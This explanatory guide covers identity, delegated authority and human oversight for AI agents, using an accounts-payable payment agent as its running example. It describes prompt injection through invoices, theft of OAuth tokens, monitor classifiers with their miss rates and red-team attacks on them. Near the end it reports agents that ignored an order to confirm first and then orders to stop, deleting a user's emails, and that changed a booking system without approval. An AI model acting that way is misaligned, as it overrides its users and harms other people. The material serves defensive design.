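The quickest arrangement is for the clerk to lend the agent her login, for example by letting it work in a browser where she has already signed in. It can then reach everything she can, including her mailbox and payslips. The log shows only her name, so if a payment is wrong, nobody can tell from the log whether she or the agent made it. To stop the agent, the company has to end her sessions or change her password, which also interrupts her work.

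A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, and companies have long used such accounts for jobs like nightly backups. When several agents and older programs share one account, it needs enough permissions for all their jobs, and each of them can use the whole set. The log shows the account but not which program used it or who made the request. Changing the password stops every program that depends on it, which gives staff a reason to delay the change.

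The third arrangement gives the agent its own account and key, and records who the agent is acting for each time it acts. The accounting system can then allow only actions that both the agent and that person are permitted to take.

| | Employee's login | Shared service account | Own identity with recorded delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the agent can reach** | Everything the employee can | Everything any program on the account needs | Only what both the user and the agent may do |
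| **What the log shows** | The employee | The account | The agent and the user |
| **How to revoke access** | End the employee's sessions or change her password | Change a secret that other programs use | Disable the agent, or withdraw one user's delegation |

Giving an agent its own identity does not by itself limit its access or record who asked it to act. An agent with its own account, broad standing access and no record of who asked is just a service account used by a single program. In security guidance for companies that build agents, Microsoft writes that teams often cannot tell whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a user's authority or a mixture. After an incident, they may have many log entries and still not know who authorised the action.

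Microsoft recommends that each log entry record the agent, its role and effective scope, the user it acted for, the resource, the action and the time. Each entry should also include a reference number that links the agent's request to what happened in other systems. Microsoft sells identity software, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies also advise developers to give every agent a distinct identity and its own cryptographic keys.

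### Tokens that name the user and the agent

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing her password. One of its extensions, token exchange, can produce a token that names both the user and the agent:

1. The clerk signs in to the company's identity server, which issues a token that identifies her.
2. The agent uses its own key to obtain a token that identifies the agent.
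3. The agent sends both tokens to the server and asks for a new one that works only for creating payments in the accounting system.
4. The server checks that the clerk may delegate this work to this agent. It then issues a short-lived token with the clerk as the subject and the agent as the actor.
5. The agent presents the new token with each payment request. The accounting system checks the token, applies the limits of both parties and logs both names.

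A company that buys a product with token exchange should check which form it uses, because the standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the clerk. The accounting system then cannot detect that an agent is involved, and the log is no better than if the agent had borrowed the clerk's login.

The token also has to describe what the clerk delegated. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary OAuth scope may allow an agent to send email without specifying the recipients or the task. A newer extension can carry a particular transaction's details, such as the payee and amount. But if the clerk types "pay today's invoices", someone or something still has to translate that into payees and amounts, which Surapani and colleagues consider a harder problem than the token's format.

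Suppose the company's British branch sets lower limits than head office. A clerk there may pay up to £10,000, while the agent's own policy allows £2,000. When the agent acts for the clerk, its limit is

min(£10,000, £2,000) = £2,000.

She has to release a £6,000 payment herself. If a trainee with no payment rights asks the agent to pay, the limit is the lower of £0 and £2,000, which is £0, so the accounting system blocks the payment.

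Now suppose the agent uses a shared account that may pay up to £100,000. The trainee asks for a £6,000 payment, and the accounting system makes it because the account has enough authority. Lowering the account's limit to £2,000 would reduce the damage, but the trainee could still cause payments of up to £2,000. Only a check of the trainee's own authority would prevent those. The agent could make that check before using the shared account, but the accounting system could not detect whether the agent had skipped it.

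The same method works for limits other than amounts. If the clerk may pay only British suppliers and the agent may pay any approved supplier, together they may pay only approved British suppliers.

### Delegation to sub-agents

When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, it should pass on only the authority that part needs. For example, if it asks a sub-agent to pay one invoice for £1,240 and passes on its own token, the sub-agent can make any payment that token allows. The first agent should instead obtain a new token that covers only this supplier, invoice and amount, and expires in ten minutes.

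Surapani and colleagues describe how delegating to a sub-agent can go wrong. The main agent gives the sub-agent a short summary of the task, and the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies its software but not the user. The tool can confirm which program is calling, but it cannot link the call to the user's request.

Token exchange can preserve that connection by listing earlier agents inside the new token. Under the standard, this list is for information, and the receiving system should base its decision only on the user, the current agent and the token's other main contents. Even a complete list therefore doesn't reduce the sub-agent's authority; the identity server has to do that by narrowing the permissions in each new token.

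Another kind of token, called a macaroon, lets its holder add restrictions that later holders cannot remove. The main agent can limit the token to a specific payee, amount and expiry time without going back to the identity server. The restrictions work only if the accounting system enforces them.

IMDA recommends that an agent's authorisation be non-transferable. A sensible reading is that an agent should not hand over its own credential but a sub-agent can receive a separate, narrower grant, even though the wording seems to rule out sub-agents. The six agencies allow delegation only with approval, or with an explicit expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

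Withdrawing authority from a whole chain remains difficult. If the clerk cancels the task at noon, a sub-agent's token may continue to work until it expires, because the cancellation may not reach the accounting system. A ten-minute token limits this delay to ten minutes at most.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. They could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records.

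One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging information. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler was supposed to write debugging information on the customer's authority and statistics on Tymshare's, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Checking file names in the compiler would not have solved this, because Tymshare would have had to update the check whenever it added a sensitive file, and some users had good reasons to write in that directory.

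Tymshare first changed the system to let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives its holder permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

A delegated token follows the same principle, since the person who requests a payment must also supply some of the authority for it. The policy monitor in front of the accounting system must also check who requested the payment. It pays with its own credential, so it could itself become a confused deputy if it checked only the amount and the supplier.

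Unlike the compiler, an agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection. If instructions hidden in an invoice trick it into making a payment while it holds the clerk's token, the payment goes out on her authority and the log records her as the user. Delegation limits the loss to £2,000 per payment but does not prevent it. To investigate such a payment fairly, the company also needs a record of which documents the agent had read, because the log shows whose authority the agent used but not what led it to make the payment.

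In a hypothetical procurement scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an attacker approves payments through a trusted agent. The company had checked the agent's permissions only when it first deployed it, and other agents gradually came to trust its output. The scenario shows that recognising an agent's identity gives little protection on its own. Requiring a user's delegated authority for every payment would have stopped the attacker from paying when no user was involved, but not from making payments within the limits of a manager who was using the agent at the time.

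In the agencies' patching scenario, the insider who asks for the firewall logs to be cleaned up is outside the privileged IT group. The agent can delete the logs but the insider presumably cannot, so a system that required both of them to have permission would refuse. If an administrator with permission to delete logs made the same request, both checks would pass. For that case, the agencies separately advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and running agents where they cannot write to the logs.

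### Testing the limit on a user's agent

IMDA offers a rule of thumb that a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than that person has. A stricter rule, that an agent may never do anything its user could not do, would prohibit some useful services. For example, an employee who has forgotten her password usually has no permission to reset passwords, so an IT agent that resets it for her must have authority she lacks. There was also a good reason for Hardy's compiler to write to a statistics file that its customers could not change.

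A better rule is for the agent to use the user's authority for whatever the user chooses, and its own authority only for fixed operations that the company has defined. After confirming who a user is, the IT agent could reset her own password, but not a colleague's just because she asked. This keeps the two sources of authority separate, which the compiler could not do.

The rule is harder to apply to an agent with several users. Suppose a clerk, a warehouse manager and a sales manager share an agent in a group chat. If the agent combines all their permissions, the sales manager can use it to make payments. If it uses only the permissions they have in common, it can hardly do anything. It could use the permissions of whoever sent each message, but if it looked up a supplier's bank details for the clerk, the others would see those details in the chat, and the details would remain in the session's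 context.

The company could run a separate session for each person and let the agent post to the group only what every member may see. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems, which are usually built around one individual, have difficulty with agents that serve people with different permissions.

Some authority belongs to a group rather than to any one person. If payments above £10,000 need approval from two clerks, an agent limited to what either clerk may do alone could never make one, even if both approved it. A standard exchanged token has only one subject, so the simplest solution is for the accounting system to collect the second approval itself.

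When the agent runs at two in the morning, there may be no user. An incoming invoice can start the work, but the supplier who sent it has no authority over the company's money. The company could save the clerk's token and use it overnight, but the log would show her name against payments she had not requested. The token would also have to stay valid for a long time, and might still work after she had moved to another job.

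For overnight work, the agent should therefore use its own identity under a grant from someone entitled to make it. For example, a finance manager could authorise it to pay matched invoices up to £2,000 until the end of the quarter. IMDA recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or for a particular person, and here the log would show that it acted independently under the manager's grant. The rule of thumb still limits the grant, so a manager who may approve only up to £50,000 could not give the agent a limit of £100,000.

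The grant should probably not end automatically when that manager leaves, since he made it on behalf of the company and suppliers still need to be paid. His successor should confirm it, and somebody has to review it each quarter because it expires. Choosing a named owner for the agent is a separate decision.

### Registers of agents and their permissions

None of this works for an agent the company doesn't know about. IMDA recommends issuing every agent identity from one central system and linking it to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The company can then find agents it no longer needs and remove their access. The six agencies go further and advise companies to refuse access to any agent or key missing from a trusted register, and to compare the register regularly with the agents that are running.

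Surapani and colleagues call unregistered agents "shadow agents." If an employee connects an assistant to company files with her own login or a shared key, the company sees only ordinary use of that login or key. They suggest making the approved route easier than the unofficial one, because strict registration can make shadow agents more common if it takes weeks.

A register entry can also go out of date while the agent's name stays the same. If an agent approved to read calendars later gains an email tool, it can do much more than its approver expected. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval when an agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes. They also distinguish suspending an agent from retiring it, and both from deleting its record, which investigators may need later.

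IMDA presents its practices as interim measures because most current authorisation systems use fixed scopes and cannot easily handle agents that create further agents. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on applying existing identity standards, including OAuth, to software and AI agents. The paper came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents example security systems. The paper invites comments on a possible project and does not set requirements.

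### Stolen tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens for Drift, a chat assistant owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts where other companies kept customer records. Google's security researchers dated the thefts to between 8 and 18 August and said hundreds of organisations might have been affected. The attackers searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

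Each customer had authorised Drift to connect to its records, and the tokens kept working for whoever held them. The attackers therefore did not need to manipulate Drift's language model or learn any customer's password. A company could protect its own passwords carefully and still lose data, because a supplier held the tokens.

Short expiry times would have offered only limited protection, because software that runs all day has to renew its tokens automatically, often with a second, longer-lived token. A thief who steals both can keep getting new ones. Expiry therefore works best when renewal also requires a private key that the thief cannot copy. Even then, the key shows only that the request comes from the right software, which may be following an injected instruction.

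Revocation also depends on whether other systems recheck the agent's permissions. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a customer-support agent relies on permission checks made when it started. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can use those old decisions to reach account-management functions, and then moves on to billing and refunds. Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling an agent and to confirm that this invalidates its tokens. The accounts-payable company could test this by disabling the agent and then requesting a one-cent payment with its old token.

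### Access to another company's system

The company controls its own accounting system, but its agent may also need to collect invoices from a supplier's website. The clerk has an account there and agrees to let the agent use it, but the supplier may object. A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows that American law has not settled whether the clerk's consent is enough.

According to Judge Smith's appeal ruling of 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to have the browser send a label that would have identified the assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon can see the customer's account but not the agent, which resembles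 someone using a borrowed login.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. According to Search Engine Journal, she treated the customer's permission and Amazon's as separate requirements.

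The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled the injunction in August because of how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Smith concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

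The court found that Amazon would probably fail because Perplexity had not accessed the system at all, so it did not decide whether a user's consent can replace the permission of the company that owns the system. In 2016, the same court had ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, which combined people's social media accounts. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that decision lets a platform revoke an outside company's access even when users have shared their credentials.

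Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Power's own systems caused messages to go onto Facebook without passing through a user's computer. An agent that runs on its maker's servers and logs in from there could look more like Power than like Comet. That comparison is also uncertain, because Smith notes that the court assumed in the earlier decision that Power had accessed Facebook's computers, without discussing whether it had.

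The appeal ruling applies only to the facts before the court and sets no general principle about agents, Retail Insight Network reported. Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*. In August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to take up the case (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

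The accounts-payable company would be unwise to rely on this ruling for its supplier's website. The clerk can delegate her own authority, but she can't change the terms on which the supplier gave her an account. The company could ask the supplier for a separate account that only lets the agent download the company's invoices. The supplier would know that an agent was using it and could close that account without locking the clerk out. If the supplier refuses, the clerk can download the invoices herself and give them to the agent.

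## Human oversight when not every output is reviewed

A payment can stay within every limit, carry the right person's authority and still be wrong. For example, the accounting system will pay an invoice that matches an order even if the warehouse has just sent half the goods back. A clerk might notice, but if the company moved its agent to acting mode to save her time, it cannot also have her check all 2,000 payments a month. It has to decide which actions she reviews, whether she does so before or after they happen, and what she can still do about them.

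### Approval, supervision and audit

When approval is required, the agent waits for a person to accept a specific action before taking it. Under supervision, it works without asking while someone watches and can interrupt. In an audit, someone examines what it has already done.

| | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | Any harm the reviewer recognises in the request, even if nobody could undo it later | Harm that looks ordinary in a single request, or that a tired reviewer overlooks |
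| **Supervision** | The rest of a sequence that has started to go wrong | Whatever the agent does before the person notices and reacts |
| **Audit** | Repeats of an error, and the loss itself if someone can still reverse it | The first effect of an action that nobody can undo |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise developers to build all three into an agent's workflow. Oversight can also begin before the agent starts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers using programming agents set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, monitored it and reviewed the results.

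The choice between these forms depends largely on how long people can still reverse an action. If d is the time they take to discover a wrong action and respond, and r is the time during which they can undo it, supervision or audit prevents the loss only when

d < r.

An employee can correct a wrong cost code in the ledger until the accounts close, so a weekly audit is enough. A bank transfer may become impossible to reverse within minutes, but if the accounting system holds each payment overnight, someone has about 15 hours to check the list before the bank opens. If the agent emails a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the disclosure cannot be undone, so only approval beforehand or a limit on the agent's permissions can prevent that harm.

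### What makes an approval effective

A reviewer needs information, time, competence and the freedom to refuse. If a clerk sees only "Pay $1,240 to supplier 417?", she has nothing to check. She needs to see the invoice, the order, the delivery record and what is unusual about the payment. IMDA recommends short, clear requests that state the risk, instead of long logs. One of its case studies describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent has its coding agent explain each complex command in plain language, including any side effects.

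But the agent's explanation can mislead. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. An agent that has followed an injected instruction may describe the payment as routine, so the facts on the clerk's screen should come from the accounting system. Many people also skip long explanations. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, several said they did not always read the reasoning their agents displayed because there was too much of it or it took too long. One felt that following it closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

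Whether a reviewer is competent depends on the decision being reviewed. The clerk can tell whether an amount matches an order, but only the manager who hired a consultant knows whether the "advice in March" on an invoice was ever given. The company should send that invoice to the manager. IMDA's example of an unqualified reviewer is someone who asks an agent to write software but lacks the engineering knowledge to judge the code.

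A reviewer who has the authority to refuse may still find it easier to approve. For example, approving may take one click, while rejecting means filling in a form and calling the supplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring reviewers to give a written reason before they approve or reject. This takes time, but it removes the advantage of simply clicking "approve".

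### Where to put the gates

IMDA lists four kinds of action that may need an approval gate:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final medical or legal decision, or doing something that may create liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
- **Atypical behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
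- **Actions the user has chosen to check**, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Taken literally, the second criterion would return all 2,000 payments to the clerk for review, so the list is better read as candidates from which a company must choose. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly says that money transfers, deletions and outside messages don't all need the same oversight, but that a developer should explicitly assign some form of oversight to each.

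Tencent's agent, for example, can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission for a particular command can last for the whole project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the agent has to ask again.

### The clerk's workload

If each review takes three minutes, checking all 2,000 invoices takes 100 hours a month. Checking only the largest 10% takes 10 hours, or about 13 if larger invoices take four minutes each. If errors are spread evenly, those 200 invoices contain only two of the 20 wrong drafts, and the reviewer stops 1.8 of them on average.

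Suppose the 1,800 smaller invoices average $640 and the 200 larger ones average $20,000. The 18 small errors then put 18 × $640 = $11,520 at risk, and the two large ones put $40,000 at risk. In her 10 hours, the clerk stops 1.8 large errors, which is only 9% of all the errors but protects $36,000, about 70% of the money at risk.

| What the clerk reviews | Hours a month | Wrong payments stopped, out of 20 | Value protected, out of $51,520 |
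|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 invoices | 100 | 18 | $46,400 |
| The largest 200 | 10 | 1.8 | $36,000 |
| A random 200 | 10 | 1.8 | $4,600 |
| 100 unusual ones, if they contain half the errors of each size | 5 | 9 | $23,200 |

A company that mainly fears a large loss should therefore gate by value. If it fears angry suppliers or unreliable accounts, it needs to catch as many errors as it can, whatever their size, and gating by value hardly helps. Gating unusual invoices, such as those from new suppliers or with amounts far above a supplier's normal bill, could do better than a value threshold or a random choice. However, the table is based on the assumption that these 100 invoices contain half the errors. The company can check this only by recording where its errors occur.

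A fixed value threshold also tells a fraudster what to stay below. Random checks avoid this problem. If the clerk examines a random tenth of the invoices and recognises fraud nine times in ten, someone who sends one false invoice a month has a 9% chance of getting caught each time. Over a year, the chance of catching him at least once is

1 − 0.91¹² ≈ 68%.

She can do these random checks after payment because they are mainly meant to estimate how often the agent is wrong and to discover repeated fraud. They are therefore an audit, and can run alongside a gate that holds large or unusual payments for approval.

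### Checking the reviewer

IMDA recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate). A very low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, and very short response times may mean that they no longer read the requests. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

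None of these measures is conclusive. When the clerk checks every draft carefully, she rejects 18 of 2,000, an override rate of 0.9%. If she stops reading, the rate falls to zero. But if the agent becomes ten times more accurate and she checks just as carefully, it falls to 0.09%, or about two rejections a month, which is hard to distinguish from inattention. Response times are also ambiguous, since she can safely approve a familiar rent payment in ten seconds.

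The company can measure her catch rate directly by putting known errors in her queue, provided the accounting system blocks those payments if she approves them. A small number of tests gives an imprecise estimate. If she catches 18 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Asking her whether she still pays attention would tell the company less. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study with 12 participants, which found that people could describe overseeing AI less carefully but might not recognise it while it was happening.

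### Approval fatigue and automation bias

The most quoted evidence that people stop reading approval requests is that users approve 93% of them. The figure comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's article about its programming agent, Claude Code, which originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. Others have repeated the figure, including Parkinson and colleagues in their proposal for elastic least privilege. Anthropic does not say how many requests it counted or how many should have been refused.

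A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Even a clerk who caught every error would approve 99% of the payment agent's drafts, because 99% are correct. By August 2026, Anthropic had reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The difference suggests that people push back when a decision seems worth their attention, although they may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

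A controlled experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

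If the accounts-payable clerk performed that badly, she would stop 2.7 of the 20 wrong payments instead of 18. She would probably do better, because she knows the company's suppliers and has to answer for the accounts, while the testers had no project of their own to protect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks where they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks from their own field found much weaker evidence of the bias or none.

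Experts can still be misled by AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw advice from an AI system. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

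Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the testers' 86.4% failure rate. Many of the assessments included correct advice, which gave the experts fewer chances to go wrong. The experts had also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. The participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), drawn from the US Military Academy and the general public, also answered first, and wrong AI advice changed their answers in only 9.0% and 3.9% of cases in the two samples. A clerk who reviews a finished draft may never form her own opinion. For the largest payments, the company could require her to enter the amount and supplier from the invoice before it shows her the agent's version. That should make her less likely to accept a wrong draft, though each review would take longer.

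### How experienced users supervise agents

People can keep control of an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (the work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

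The data fit that account, but they do not show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more help. Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way because a developer can run the code to see whether it works, while the clerk cannot find out whether the company owes money by making the payment.

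Anthropic also had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requiring human approval for only those actions would interrupt a typical agent about eight times in 1,000 actions. The payment agent would be interrupted more often, because its main job is paying people.

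Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The company benefits when customers let its agents run for longer, but its experiment suggests that frequent approval requests are a weak safeguard. The experiment does not show that people would be equally careless if they saw only a few serious requests a week.

### Automated reviewers

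If people approve routine requests without reading them, software could review those requests instead. In August 2026 Anthropic began making this feature, called "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In the design Anthropic described, harmless actions such as reading a file run immediately, and a separate language model, called a classifier, checks riskier actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker could have hidden instructions.

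A classifier runs a fast check that flags anything suspicious, then a slower check that reconsiders the flagged actions. If it blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through. Together, the checks missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a proposed code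 change, did not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped six of the 116 that it allowed, so sending every command to both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The AI safety company Apollo Research also designed attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, though Anthropic had seen some of the attacks while strengthening it.

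Anthropic also reported that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained seriously harmful actions the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because it covers only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, because a language model graded those sessions, and because users of the two modes may have been doing different work.

These error rates would be attractive for the payment agent. A classifier that blocked 89% of the 20 wrong payments and 0.4% of the 1,980 correct ones would stop about 18 wrong payments and 8 correct ones. The clerk could examine all 26 in less than 80 minutes. If she caught nine in ten of the wrong ones, she would release about two, in addition to the two the classifier had missed. About four wrong payments would go out, compared with two after 100 hours of careful review.

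Nobody has shown that those rates would apply to invoices. A payment to the wrong supplier is harder to spot than a command that deletes a database, because it looks like a correct payment until someone compares it with the order. A policy monitor can already make that comparison, so a classifier would mainly be useful for problems that no rule covers. The company would have to test the classifier on past invoices with known errors.

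Anthropic says the classifier cannot simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that people should still check important changes to live systems themselves. Automated review could help them do this well by reducing the number of routine requests they have to handle.

### An agent told to confirm first

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she added, "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting her emails anyway. She twice told it to stop, in different words, and it carried on until she ran to the computer it was on and ended its processes.

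Most of what is publicly known comes from Yue, including screenshots of her orders to stop, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes. According to the OECD incident database entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but an AI system generated that summary. The main events are not in serious doubt, since Yue had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her.

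She had asked the agent to get her approval before acting, but her request was only an instruction in its context, and nothing in the email system enforced it. Compaction, which shortens older text to make room for new text, probably caused the failure. The large inbox probably filled the context, and the software appears to have dropped her instruction while keeping the task of tidying the inbox.

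The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to go from there to her full inbox, which was so large that the agent stopped following the instruction. The trial therefore did not test the condition that caused the failure. Similarly, a trial of the payment agent with 20 invoices could miss a problem that appears only after 90.

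A real approval gate would have let the agent read Yue's mail and mark messages for deletion, but only Yue could have deleted them. She would then have lost no email even if the instruction had disappeared from the agent's context.

### Stopping an agent

Yue's stop messages failed because they went to the same agent that was ignoring her earlier instruction. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw had a built-in command triggered by a plain "stop", but someone watching her emails disappear may not remember the exact word. A stop control should work outside the model and do the same thing however the user phrases the request. For the payment agent, the clerk could press a button that makes the accounting system reject the agent's credential.

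Even a reliable stop control takes effect only after someone decides to use it. The agent normally pays 95 invoices in two hours, or one every 76 seconds. If the clerk needs two minutes to notice a problem and press the button, one or two more payments go out. If the agent malfunctioned and sent a payment every two seconds, 60 would go out in that time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. A limit of one payment a minute would let the agent finish its normal work on time and would hold a malfunctioning agent to about two payments before the clerk stopped it.

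Stopping the agent can also leave work half done. If the agent marks an invoice as paid before sending the money, an interruption between those steps leaves the supplier unpaid, and the ledger doesn't show it. If it sends the money first, the same interruption could lead someone to pay twice. The accounting system should therefore finish or cancel the current payment before the stop takes effect, and someone should compare the ledger with the bank's records before restarting the agent.

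The company also has to decide what happens when nobody is available to approve a payment. IMDA recommends blocking actions by default if reviewers cannot be reached or the approval system fails. This is safer than letting payments through, but if the only clerk who can approve them falls ill, suppliers go unpaid and her colleagues may look for ways around the approval step. A second person with authority to approve payments would make the default easier to keep.

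### Undoing what an agent has done

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise developers to keep earlier versions of an agent so that they can return it to behaviour known to be safe. Rolling back the agent may prevent further errors, such as wrong payments, but it does not reverse those already made.

If the company discovers a bad change at three o'clock and restores its ledger database to its state at nine that morning, it also loses six hours of correct entries. The restore doesn't change the bank's records, so the ledger may show invoices as unpaid when the money has already gone. Reversing only the affected entries is usually better, but it requires a log of what the agent changed and what was there before.

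When an action takes effect outside the company's own systems, people often cannot undo it and can only compensate for it. A supplier that receives $1,240 twice can return the second payment or deduct it from the next bill, but the company depends on the supplier to do so. Someone who receives confidential balances can promise to delete them, but the company cannot make that person forget what they read.

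Developers can avoid some of these problems by having agents prefer actions that people can undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends drafts, trial runs that change nothing, recycle bins and work done in stages. An agent that moves old supplier records to an archive for 30 days is almost as useful as one that deletes them, and gives an auditor time to find mistakes.

Whether an agent's action can be undone can also depend on people its user never meets. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a reported case in which an AI assistant made unapproved changes to a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The directorate recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users. If the assistant's owner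 had audited its work, they might have seen only that the booking succeeded, and the customer who lost a place would have had no way of knowing why.

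## Legal duties that depend on who decides and who acts

A company can usually choose whether to approve its agent's actions beforehand or audit them afterwards. Some laws restrict that choice by imposing different duties depending on whether software advises a person or makes the decision itself. These laws mostly don't apply when the accounts-payable agent pays other companies. But they may apply when a supplier is a sole trader, whose invoices contain personal data, or when the company uses another agent to screen job applicants or set wages. Hospitals and stockbrokers must follow further rules.

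### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

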